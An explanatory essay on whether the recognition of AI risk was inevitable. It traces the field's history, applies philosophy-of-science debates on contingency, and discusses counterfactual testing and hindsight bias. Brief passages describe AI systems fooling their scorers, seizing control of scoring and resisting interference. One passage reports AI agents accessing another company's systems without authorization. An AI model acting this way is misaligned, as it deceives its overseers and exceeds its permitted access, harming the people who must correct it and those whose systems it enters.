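# Was the recognition of AI risk inevitable?

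## What happened, and what is in dispute?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control or otherwise causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In 2000 only a few writers and futurists took it seriously. By the end of 2023 many leading AI researchers did too, and governments had held their first summit on the safety of advanced AI. People who lived through that change disagree about its cause. Some think it depended on particular individuals who happened to start early, meet one another and find funding. Others think people would have become just as alarmed once machines could hold a conversation, regardless of who had written about the risk beforehand.

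The dispute is about recognition, the process by which researchers and governments came to treat AI risk as a real problem. Whether the risk is as large as those who warn of it believe is a separate question, and still open. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the most pessimistic of them, lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to make an AI system want the right things, whether a system that wanted the wrong things could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

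### The worry in outline

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment is difficult because developers can usually train a system only on a stand-in for what they want. For example, if they train an assistant by scoring its answers for helpfulness, they reward answers that look helpful to the scorer. For a weak system, being helpful is the easiest way to look helpful. A much more capable system might score higher by fooling the scorer, or by taking over the scoring process and preventing anyone from interfering with it.

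The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word superintelligence for an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious, and it draws on two general ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a smarter system need not have kinder aims. Instrumental convergence holds that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

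Critics have challenged most of these steps. Burden and colleagues discuss one objection that compares AI to aircraft. Most possible aeroplane designs leave some window open, yet nobody builds planes like that, so counting possible designs is a poor guide to the ones engineers choose. Burden and colleagues concluded that the case remained at least plausible despite the criticisms, and cited one detailed evaluation that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%.

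### From one institute to a government summit

Warnings about machines beyond human control are much older than 2000 (the mathematician I. J. Good gave a famous one in 1965). In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to alignment between 2000 and 2003, after Yudkowsky realized that there would be a problem. Other records suggest a slower change. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute stated in its tax filings until 2006 that its mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and Burden and colleagues find the date of the change unclear. By 2001, Yudkowsky was writing about how to make such a system safe, in *Creating Friendly AI*,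 so he probably worried about safety early, while the institute took some years to give up its ambition to build such a system.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* credits its founding mainly to one large gift from the entrepreneur James Martin. The institute closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) describes its closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, as something like an oral history by some of its members, neither unbiased nor complete. The same caution applies to much of what is known about this period, because the participants wrote most of the accounts.

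In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and Yudkowsky's posts there grew into LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded much of the work on AI risk, understood that Yudkowsky's institute had spent several years mainly explaining the problem by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference. The institute turned to technical research in 2013. Around then it also developed closer ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two institutes, LessWrong and later effective altruism were the core of the early community, meaning the people and organizations that worked on AI risk before it was widely accepted. The community's main early funders were the investors Peter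 Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine-learning researcher's memoir, recalls that Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, had raised the subject at a conference panel in 2013, and that Russell, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark published a joint warning a few months before the book appeared. Most AI researchers were unmoved, and many dismissed the book as philosophy. Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, had been taking over the field since 2012, and people who worked on it dismissed Russell as belonging to an older school. Its three most prominent figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played the worry down, though Bengio soon softened. Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, likened it to worrying about overpopulation on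 Mars.

The subject began to gain acceptance in machine learning in 2016, with the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the first workshop on AI safety at one of the field's top conferences. Open mockery became rarer, but the memoir does not describe researchers being won over. When its author told a stranger at a conference about trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say that was cool and move on to computer vision.

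OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May a one-sentence statement organized by the Center for AI Safety listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Well-known AI researchers signed both. That November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes.

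### Where attention stands in late 2026

Public worry about AI is now widespread in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These fears only partly match those of the early community. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

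Concern has also grown unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same improvements in AI, so the difference counts against the view that capabilities (what AI systems can do at a given time) produce concern without help from politics. However, the comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, so it can't measure the release's initial effect on concern.

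Two events in 2026 brought AI risk before Congress. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorization. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the incident dominated a Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" on September 30. The second was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic after four months and wrote in early September that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, but the House leadership showed little sign of hurry, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think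 he's wrong."

Later that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would slow their companies' development work, AI executives briefed the UN Security Council, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for talks about AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that President Trump had nonetheless played down the need to slow. The Center for American Progress, a mainstream Democratic-leaning think tank, urges Congress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* to act on the danger of AI systems that do AI research themselves.

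Political committees focused on AI also spent $72.3 million on the November midterms, and Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, attributes $44.4 million of that to AI safety and populist groups. It is hard to say how much the money mattered. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The House figure is rougher because the AI model Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives.

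### Five stages of recognition

It helps to break recognition into stages, because a person may have been necessary for one and irrelevant to another. The dates below are approximate, and the stages overlap.

| Stage | Roughly when | Main markers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone states the idea | Well before 2000 | Good's 1965 warning, among others |
| Someone argues it in detail | 2001 to 2014 | *Creating Friendly AI*; Bostrom's papers; *Superintelligence* |
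| People organize around it | From 2000, with much more money after 2014 | The two institutes; LessWrong; Open Philanthropy's grants |
| Many AI researchers accept it | A foothold in 2016, broad acceptance in 2023 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"; the 2023 letters |
| Governments act on it | From 2023, and far from complete in 2026 | The Bletchley summit; the safety institutes; the US-China channel |

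Good's warning was in print for more than three decades before anyone built an organization around the problem, so publishing the idea was not enough to make people organize. By 2016 the worry had a detailed literature, several institutes and a wealthy foundation behind it, yet most machine-learning researchers still thought it a distraction or a very distant concern. Argument and organization alone had not persuaded them, so something else must have helped change their minds in 2023.

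### The rival claims

On one account, recognition depended on a handful of people, their meetings and their luck. Philosophers would call such an outcome contingent, meaning that a small change in the past would have changed it. The institute that did so much to spread the idea started out with the opposite purpose and changed course because its founder's views changed. Bostrom's institute needed a donor. A blog had to grow into a community, and the community had to find investors who would pay for work that few university departments wanted. Without one or two of these developments, perhaps nobody would have had a worked-out theory of AI risk when the chatbots arrived.

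On this view, chatbots would not have led people to the theory either. The researchers closest to deep learning watched it improve for years and mostly dismissed the worry, as they had reason to, because their careers and companies depended on the field's success. Engineers who had never heard of alignment could have patched each lie a chatbot told as an ordinary bug and forgotten it. It is strange for an industry's executives to say publicly that their product might kill everyone. Those who say it most prominently run OpenAI and Anthropic, companies founded with safety as a stated aim.

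On the opposing account, people need little theory to worry about AI. A machine that talks and acts, and gets better at both every year, raises the question of who controls it, and a century of robot stories had already made that question familiar to nearly everyone. The early community made its case for more than a decade, but the researchers it most needed to persuade were politely indifferent. *Diary of a Doomer*, written by someone who was making that case at the time, attributes the next big change to technology rather than culture, because large language models showed researchers that the problems were real. The Senate hearing of 2026 fits this account, since a senator can see what is wrong with a break-in without knowing the paperclip story. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had gone into other work, other people would have seen the same evidence, and some of them would have raised the alarm.

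Neither account easily explains all the evidence. The early advocates persuaded few researchers before the machines improved, which is odd if their work was decisive. It is also hard to ignore that some people were already prepared to warn about the risk when the machines did improve, which suggests that better machines alone may not have been enough. The organization behind the first 2023 letter had existed for nine years, and the alarm in Congress in September 2026 began with a post by a former Anthropic researcher, two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

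A mixed position holds that AI capabilities made recognition inevitable, but that people determined when it came and what form it took. In *evalu's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer evalu takes a version of this position. The post says AI safety would have been "picked up" anyway, but without Yudkowsky and the other early figures it might have become a movement of clever, panicked people who favored whatever ideas spread most easily and avoided quarrels with their allies. On this view, the early community's real contribution was a habit of careful reasoning. One skeptical commenter replies that subcultures commonly believe they are unusually virtuous in just this way, so members should discount the intuition. Another thinks the unflattering description fits the part of the existing movement that works with AI companies.

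The mixed position can be too easy to hold, because it fits almost any history until someone specifies how long the delay would have been. If it would have been a year, the early community had a modest influence on timing. If it would have been ten or fifteen years, recognition might have been inevitable but still have come after the systems it was about, too late to be useful.

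## What would make the recognition of AI risk contingent or inevitable?

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over whether physics or biology could have turned out differently. Ian Hacking, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, gave the dispute its present form. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), he asked whether, if one investigation gets correct results, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would get them too. Inevitabilists answer yes and contingentists answer no. Their arguments apply only partly to AI risk, but they show how easily two people can mean different things by "inevitable".

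### Quarks and the speed of light

Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, took his main example from Andrew Pickering's history of high-energy physics in the 1970s. Pickering, who didn't deny that quarks exist, thought physicists could have kept their older theories and detectors and built an equally successful physics with nothing like a quark in it. Most physicists find this absurd. The Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow wrote that any intelligent alien would have come upon the same logical system to explain protons and supernovae. Another laureate, Steven Weinberg, held that Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, must follow from any sound physics. Hacking was less sure. He suggested that physicists might never have needed the mathematics in which Maxwell's equations are written if Charles Babbage had somehow produced fast modern computers by 1850.

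Both sides accept that small accidents can change the history of science. Murray Gell-Mann, who named the quark, might have become an expert on jaguars instead, and funding for particle physics might have ended in 1946. They disagree about whether particle physics, if it had gone ahead and flourished, would have included quarks.

Inevitabilists have trouble stating their view in a way that is both plausible and informative. *State of the field*, Kinzel's survey of the debate, discusses Hacking's example of the speed of light, which is about 186,000 miles per second. Ole Römer worked hard on the problem in the 17th century and arrived at about 140,000, so serious work doesn't guarantee the right figure. An inevitabilist can reply that Römer would have found the modern value if he had used precise modern instruments and made no mistakes. That is surely true, but it is close to a tautology,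 because it amounts to saying that people who do exactly what modern physicists did will get the same result.

The same thing can happen with AI risk. Someone could say that recognition was inevitable once the world had ChatGPT, famous scientists who were willing to speak, journalists who already knew the argument and a nonprofit ready to circulate an open letter. But these conditions are most of the history of 2023, so they naturally lead to the same result. The claim is worth arguing about only if it leaves something out, and the obvious choice is the early community.

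Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, goes further and argues that conditional claims of this kind always fail, because every condition has a history that could have gone another way. That seems too strong. One such claim is that, given chatbots as good as those of 2023, researchers would have become alarmed even if nobody had written about the risk beforehand. The chatbots did have a history of their own, but the claim could easily be false, and people who accept it have a real disagreement with people who don't.

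### Contingent questions and contingent answers

Hacking's own view lies between Pickering's and Glashow's. According to Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, Hacking placed the contingency in the questions that scientists ask. A "live" question is one that makes sense within the theories of its time, and history and culture affect which questions become live. Once scientists ask a live question, the proper answer to it is inevitable in a meaningful sense. Glashow's aliens might well agree with human physicists about protons if they studied protons, but they might not find protons interesting.

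Recognition of AI risk is mostly a case of researchers coming to take a question seriously. Good had raised it by 1965, but most AI researchers didn't treat it as a question for them until 2023, and no experiment had settled the answer by then. Weinberg's idea that research follows "the pull of reality" therefore gives less support to inevitabilism here than in physics. A wrong value for the speed of light will sooner or later cause trouble for someone who relies on it, but researchers can neglect a question about future machines for decades without getting any experiment wrong.

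Some of the argument from reality does carry over, because parts of the subject have answers that people can find. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and competent investigators with no theory of AI risk could have established what the agents did. But they might have filed it as a security fault rather than as an instance of a general problem. The theory may also be partly inevitable. If instrumental convergence is correct, anyone who thinks carefully about very capable systems is likely to notice it. The theory's content would then depend less on its authors than its date did. Evidence that several people had reached the idea independently would support this.

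*Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* (Aylward, 2019) distinguishes the pull of reality from two other grounds for inevitabilism. One is that the evidence left scientists only one rational choice, which is hard to maintain for AI risk while well-informed people disagree about the same systems. The other is that an idea was "in the air", as some historians believe natural selection was in Victorian England. This fits AI risk much better, since by 2023 the public had grown up on robot stories and was talking to machines every day.

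Aylward points out that arguments of this type awkwardly make the outcome depend on social conditions, which most people would call contingent. The inevitabilist then has to either accept that the result was inevitable only under those conditions or show that the conditions were inevitable too. For AI risk, showing the conditions were inevitable means arguing that capable, talkative machines would have been built regardless. That is plausible, given how many companies wanted to build them, but it needs its own evidence.

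Hacking asked whether a different science could have been equally successful. People can think the recognition of AI risk was contingent without believing that a world without it would have done equally well, and many of them think it would have done worse. In *Nature and history*, a philosophical study of how historians explain science, Bouterse (2016) drops the requirement of equal success and asks only whether science could have developed differently, which is the better question here.

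### What is contingent, and on what

Hacking invited readers to rate themselves from 1, for a strong inevitabilist, to 5, for a strong contingentist, and gave himself a 2. Martin thinks the scale is a mistake. Two people who both believe that science might have gone differently can have views with almost nothing in common, because they have different parts of science and different causes in mind. He would ask them which element of science they think is contingent, in what way, and on what.

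Martin borrows a distinction between two kinds of contingency from the philosopher John Beatty. An outcome may be unpredictable, meaning the same starting point could have led elsewhere, or it may depend on earlier events, meaning a different starting point would have led elsewhere. Martin adds that "unpredictable" can mean only that a particular set of causes isn't enough to explain the outcome, not that the outcome is random. People who call the recognition of AI risk contingent usually seem to mean that AI capabilities alone don't explain it. For example, capabilities alone don't explain the gap in worry that opened between American liberals and conservatives after 2023, but politics may, so the gap need not be a matter of chance.

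Martin then lists five elements of science that might have been different, and each has a counterpart in the history of AI risk:

- Everyday details, which he calls trivial contingency. Yudkowsky might have chosen another phrase than "Friendly AI".
- Social structures. There might have been no LessWrong, or a university department in its place.
- Methods. The first people to study the problem might have run experiments on trained networks instead of reasoning about hypothetical superintelligences.
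- Interpretations. Engineers might have seen a chatbot's lies as ordinary bugs.
- Theories. The field might have settled on an account that contradicts the orthogonality thesis, for example that more intelligent systems tend to acquire better goals.

Whether a community was bound to form around AI risk is a separate question from whether researchers were bound to interpret the behavior of advanced systems as alarming. Someone could consistently think that the community was a historical accident but that researchers would have been alarmed anyway. Another person could think that some community was bound to form, since people form communities around most things, but that its particular interpretation was an accident. Neither view is more contingentist than the other, because each treats one of the two developments as an accident.

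Acceptance may also have depended on something other than a person, such as the order in which AI abilities arrived. If the first AI systems to impress the public had designed proteins rather than held conversations, fewer people might have wondered what the machines wanted. Recognition would then be contingent, but the early community would deserve no special credit for it.

Kinzel builds on Martin's list and points out that many inevitabilists and contingentists disagree less than they seem to. An inevitabilist who says that a result was bound to follow under certain conditions admits that it depended on those conditions, while a contingentist who attributes a result to local causes usually thinks that those causes produced it reliably. Their remaining disagreement is about which causes produced the result. For the recognition of AI risk, the main candidates are the machines and the people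 who had already written about them.

Kinzel also separates the short term from the long term. Scientists might have rejected a result at first, and their successors might still have accepted it. The philosopher Léna Soler thinks the serious dispute is about the long term. In her thought experiment, two isolated communities of physicists start from the same point and each asks its own questions. She finds contingency interesting only if both succeed and no later work could reconcile their results. By that standard, a world that took AI risk seriously in 2040 instead of 2023 would not be evidence of contingency, because it would have reached the same conclusion.

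AI risk differs most from physics in how much the timing of recognition matters. Quarks would still be there if physicists took decades longer to discover them, but dangerous AI systems might arrive before people agree that they are dangerous, and agreement reached afterwards may be of little use. A delay that a philosopher of physics could reasonably ignore may therefore be the most important thing to know about the recognition of AI risk.

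### The demand for an alternative

In Hacking's account, physicists tell contingentists, who think physics could have been different, to "put up or shut up" and show them the different physics. As Soler reconstructs the argument behind this demand, only a real alternative science that asks similar questions and is equally good would convincingly support contingency. Nobody has produced one, so on this argument contingency has no plausibility for now and inevitability is the default.

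Kidd says that nobody could meet the demand for a rival science, because building one would take as much money, time and people as the actual science did. Soler observes that scientists tend to settle on one theory and drop its competitors, so few alternatives survive long enough to serve as evidence. If one did, an inevitabilist could always say that it would fail later. Aylward objects that the demand puts the whole burden of proof on contingentists. That would be fair only if inevitabilism were the justified default, and he finds no good argument that it is. A contingentist could just as well demand that inevitabilists produce one scientific result that could not have gone otherwise.

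In arguments about AI risk, skeptics of the early community can ask to see a world that had ChatGPT but no Yudkowsky and in which nobody worried, while its admirers can ask to see the same world with everyone worried. Nobody can produce either, but smaller pieces of evidence are available, such as researchers who became alarmed without encountering the early community's arguments, or technologies that became dangerous without anyone raising an alarm. These bear on particular claims and can make them seem more or less likely, even if they would never persuade a determined opponent.

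Aylward wants philosophers to stop defending contingency or inevitability for science in general and to examine cases one at a time, without a default. The sciences differ so much in their methods and subjects that showing one result to be contingent is little evidence about the next. The stages of recognizing AI risk differ at least as much. One person can write an article about dangerous machines, but getting governments to act takes thousands of people, many of whom have other priorities, so there is little reason to expect the same verdict for both.

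An outcome can also start out contingent and become inevitable. Aylward borrows an idea from the philosopher Ronald Giere, that a result becomes inevitable once no plausible event could still divert it. Kidd gives a colleague's example: Allied victory in the Second World War was not inevitable in early 1939, but it was by late 1944. The acceptance of AI risk may have been quite fragile in 2000 and hard to stop by 2020, when the literature, the funding and most of the people were in place. If so, the answer to "Would it have happened without Yudkowsky?" depends on the date at which we imagine removing him.

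### Necessity as insensitivity

In *Historical contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem defines an outcome as contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the degree that it is not. Bouterse pictures this as a set of lines running forward in time, one for each possible history. The outcome is contingent if lines that start close together spread apart, and necessary if lines that start far apart come together.

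The definition doesn't depend on whether the universe is deterministic. Bouterse illustrates this with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Two people who believe that every event has a sufficient cause can still disagree about whether the First World War would have happened if the archduke had survived.

Ben-Menahem's definition also separates necessity from causation. If a historian traced a chain of readers, donors and employees from Yudkowsky's institute in 2000 to the open letters of 2023, that would show that the institute was a cause of recognition. It would not show that recognition was contingent on the institute, because something similar might have happened by another route in most histories without it. Much of the evidence that people offer for the early community's importance likewise establishes only influence, which is compatible with recognition being either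 contingent or inevitable.

How sensitive an event looks also depends on how we describe it, as Ben-Menahem discusses in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 was sensitive to many things, including who governed Britain that year. An event described more broadly, as "some international meeting about the dangers of AI within a few years of ChatGPT", is far less sensitive. People who disagree about whether governments would have acted anyway may be describing the action at different levels of detail.

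### A claim in four parts

A useful claim about AI risk therefore has to specify four things: a stage of recognition S, a date T, a person, group or event X to remove from history, and a path C that AI capabilities follow. The claim is then a probability:

P(S by T | X removed, C)

This is the probability that the world reaches stage S by date T if history runs without X and AI improves along path C. We compare it with the same probability with X left in. The stage was contingent on X if the probability is high with X and much lower without it, and inevitable as far as X is concerned if the probability is high in both cases. The probability may also be low in both cases, even for something that did happen. Calling recognition inevitable without qualification means claiming that the probability stays high for every small change X that anyone might make, which is Ben-Menahem's insensitivity.

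Some choices of T, C and X make the answer too easy. The probability can only rise as T gets later, so "it would have happened eventually" is the safest claim and the least informative. C should describe what the machines can do, not what people concluded from it, because otherwise the claim becomes a tautology like the one about the speed of light. X needs a starting date, as the Allied victory example shows.

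We also have to choose whether to hold C fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic began with safety as a stated aim, so a world without the early community might have had different AI companies and a different pace of progress. Holding C fixed isolates the warnings' effect on opinion, while letting it vary gives the whole effect of removing the community, which is harder to estimate.

The three examples below keep C fixed at its actual course. The answers are judgments, since nobody can measure these probabilities.

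| Stage (S) | Date (T) | Removed (X) | Contingent on X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone states the idea | End of 2000 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | No |
| People organize around it | End of 2004 | Yudkowsky, from the start of 2000 | Probably |
| Many AI researchers accept it | End of 2023 | The whole early community, from the start of 2000 | Disputed |

The probability in the first example is 1, because Good had published his warning decades earlier. Removing Yudkowsky and Bostrom changes nothing.

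In the second example the probability is probably low, perhaps 10 or 20%. Nobody but Yudkowsky had founded an organization in the decades after Good's warning, and Bostrom's institute came a year too late to count. If T moves from 2004 to 2026 and everything else stays the same, the probability becomes very high. By then AI was a huge industry and some of its failures were public, so it is hard to believe that nobody else would have started an institute. The founding of an organization by 2004 was therefore contingent on Yudkowsky, but its founding by 2026 was close to inevitable.

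People mostly argue about the third example. Someone who thinks advances in AI persuaded researchers might put the probability at 80%, while someone who thinks researchers needed a ready-made theory might put it at 20%. They could agree on much more if C were different. For example, if AI had improved more slowly and nothing like ChatGPT had appeared until 2033, most researchers would probably have been as unconvinced in 2023 as they were in 2016, with or without the early community.

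## How can claims about a history that did not happen be tested?

Nobody can measure how likely AI researchers would have been to accept AI risk by 2023 without the early community, because history happened only once and included that community. A claim about what would have happened if the past had been different is called a counterfactual, and many historians distrust such claims. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) cites the historian E. H. Carr's dismissal of them as "parlour games" and describes a temptation to invent "counterfactuals of convenience", which support what their inventor already believed. For example, an admirer of Yudkowsky will probably imagine that the world would be worse without him.

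Historians can't do without counterfactuals. Anyone who says that *Superintelligence* caused researchers to discuss AI risk implies that without the book they would probably have discussed it less, later or differently. Levy finds this kind of implication in nearly all causal statements. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains why having only one history makes the implication hard to check. One case can't show what happens both with a cause and without it, so a researcher must either imagine the case without the cause or find other real cases that lacked it. Comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual, because the researcher has to assume that if the cause had been absent from a case that had it, the other influences on the outcome would not have been systematically different.

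Such claims are harder to test when several possible causes occur together. Fearon discusses a study of why attempts to install corporatist government, in which the state organizes interest groups, succeeded in some Latin American states and failed in others. The study listed five conditions. All were broadly favorable where the attempts succeeded and broadly unfavorable where they failed, so one or two of them could explain all the outcomes. The events of 2023 pose the same problem, because capable chatbots and an already developed theory of their dangers were both present.

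### Rules for an imagined change

In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published an influential set of criteria for counterfactuals, which Levy builds on. Under these criteria, a counterfactual should make clear what changes and what is supposed to follow. The change should be small, and the parts of the story should be consistent with one another and with what is known about how people behave. The reasoning should also have implications that someone can check against real evidence.

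A small change is one that could easily have happened, such as an assassin missing his target. Bouterse's test is whether the change contradicts what is known about the time and place. By this test, Caesar could have decided not to cross the Rubicon but could not have worn a watch, even though no law of physics forbids it. Bostrom could likewise have chosen a different subject for his book in 2012. A 21st century in which nobody ever wonders whether machines might get out of control is closer to the watch example, because so many robot stories were already in circulation.

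At least one argument that science could have developed differently has been worked out in detail. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics that makes the same predictions as the standard one but gives every particle a definite position. Trizio, in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, recounts James Cushing's argument that physicists could have had this theory in the 1920s. In his account, they needed only a few further results, all within reach at the time, and whether they reached them depended on the order in which a handful of people had their ideas. Cushing's case is unusually strong because the alternative theory exists and physicists can inspect it, an advantage that no claim about AI risk has.

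The change must also fit with everything the argument holds fixed. Fearon takes this requirement from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called it cotenability. For example, some scholars blame the First World War on a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief in 1914 that attackers had the advantage. Their claim requires imagining 1914 without that belief, but one critic replied that leaders who trusted in defense would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. Fearon expects single decisions to pass this test more easily than large causes such as nationalism. This is a problem for the most disputed claim about AI risk, which requires imagining history from 2000 onward without a whole community and everything it funded or started.

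Another objection is that the change could never have occurred. The social theorist Jon Elster thought it pointless to ask whether Americans without railroads would have invented the gasoline engine sooner, since any theory good enough to answer this would also show that the railroads had to come when they did. Fearon disagrees, because an event that was bound to happen can still have effects. Even if somebody like Yudkowsky was bound to turn up, it makes sense to ask what difference he made.

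Historians should then write out every step between the change and the outcome. Levy prefers predictions over short periods, and arithmetic supports this preference: a story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, is only 33% likely overall. Levy also asks whether people would have acted to put history back on its original course. For example, a donor who wanted research on AI risk and found no institute doing it might have funded a new one. Historians should also compare each story with a rival one, because almost any story sounds plausible on its own.

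Something can pass all these tests and still not be an interesting cause. A cause worth naming should also make the outcome noticeably more likely than it would otherwise have been. Pascal remarked that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. The First World War might then never have happened, but her nose made that war no more likely than countless other things that could have followed. The recognition of AI risk, in exactly the form it took, must likewise have depended on thousands of small things, including whether Yudkowsky's parents met.

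### When a second cause is waiting

Suppose a kitchen catches fire and Anna, who lives across the road, calls the fire department. Her neighbor Ben has also seen the smoke and is about to call, but he notices Anna on the phone and puts his away. The fire engine comes because of Anna's call. If she had been out, Ben would have called and the engine would have come perhaps a minute later. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases like this, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced.

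Preemption is an exception to the rule that removing a cause removes its effect, and it also distorts the evidence. Anna called the fire department before Ben could, so the department's log contains only her call. An investigator who had only the log would wrongly conclude that the house would have burned down without her.

Historians can overlook people who might have developed an idea if someone else had not done it first. For example, a philosopher who might have written a book about dangerous AI in 2015 sees that Bostrom has already written one, so she reviews it or takes a job at his institute. Historians later count her as an example of Bostrom's influence, which is correct, but she might also have written a similar book without him. Possible replacements can also be hard to recognize because each one was unlikely to act. A historian who examined ten people separately would find no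 likely founder if each had a one in five chance of starting an organization within a decade. But if their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them would have started one is 89%.

We shouldn't assume that someone else would have made every discovery if the person who made it had not. Evidence that such a person existed could include an abandoned manuscript, a rejected grant proposal, or a lecture on the same idea from before the famous book came out. Timing also matters. If Anna hadn't reported a fire and Ben had called an hour later, the fire engine would still have come, but the house would already have burned down.

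### How people misjudge what might have been

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) reports the best-known experiments on hindsight. Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One account described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event had ended, which was false for three of every four of those groups. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

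Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3% among students who didn't know the ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

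The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.78 on average if they had read of a British victory, and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. Good's 1965 warning may have gained importance in the same way. Since 2023 it has looked like the start of concern about AI risk, but if AI researchers had never become worried, historians might remember it as a curiosity, if at all.

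Some of the increase could be reasonable, since an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff acknowledged this, but his next experiment makes the explanation less convincing. He gave 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as if they didn't know them. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known. In a third experiment, students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

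Psychologists now call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on it, but replications of Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. The other failure's result is worded almost identically, so it may come from the same participants. The bias is probably real, given how many other studies have found it, but these results don't justify subtracting a fixed 10 points from one's opinions about history.

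Hindsight bias favors the view that the recognition of AI risk was inevitable, because everyone who now asks the question knows that many researchers did become alarmed. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes how the bias can also make people overconfident, so that those who find past events unsurprising may be badly surprised by later ones. Someone who thinks scientists were always going to notice this danger may trust them too readily to notice the next one.

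*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts on world politics who were committed to a general theory of history, and who disliked leaving questions open, tended to reject suggestions that a familiar event had nearly gone another way. But imagining the alternatives in detail could push experts toward the opposite mistake, overestimating how likely those alternatives were.

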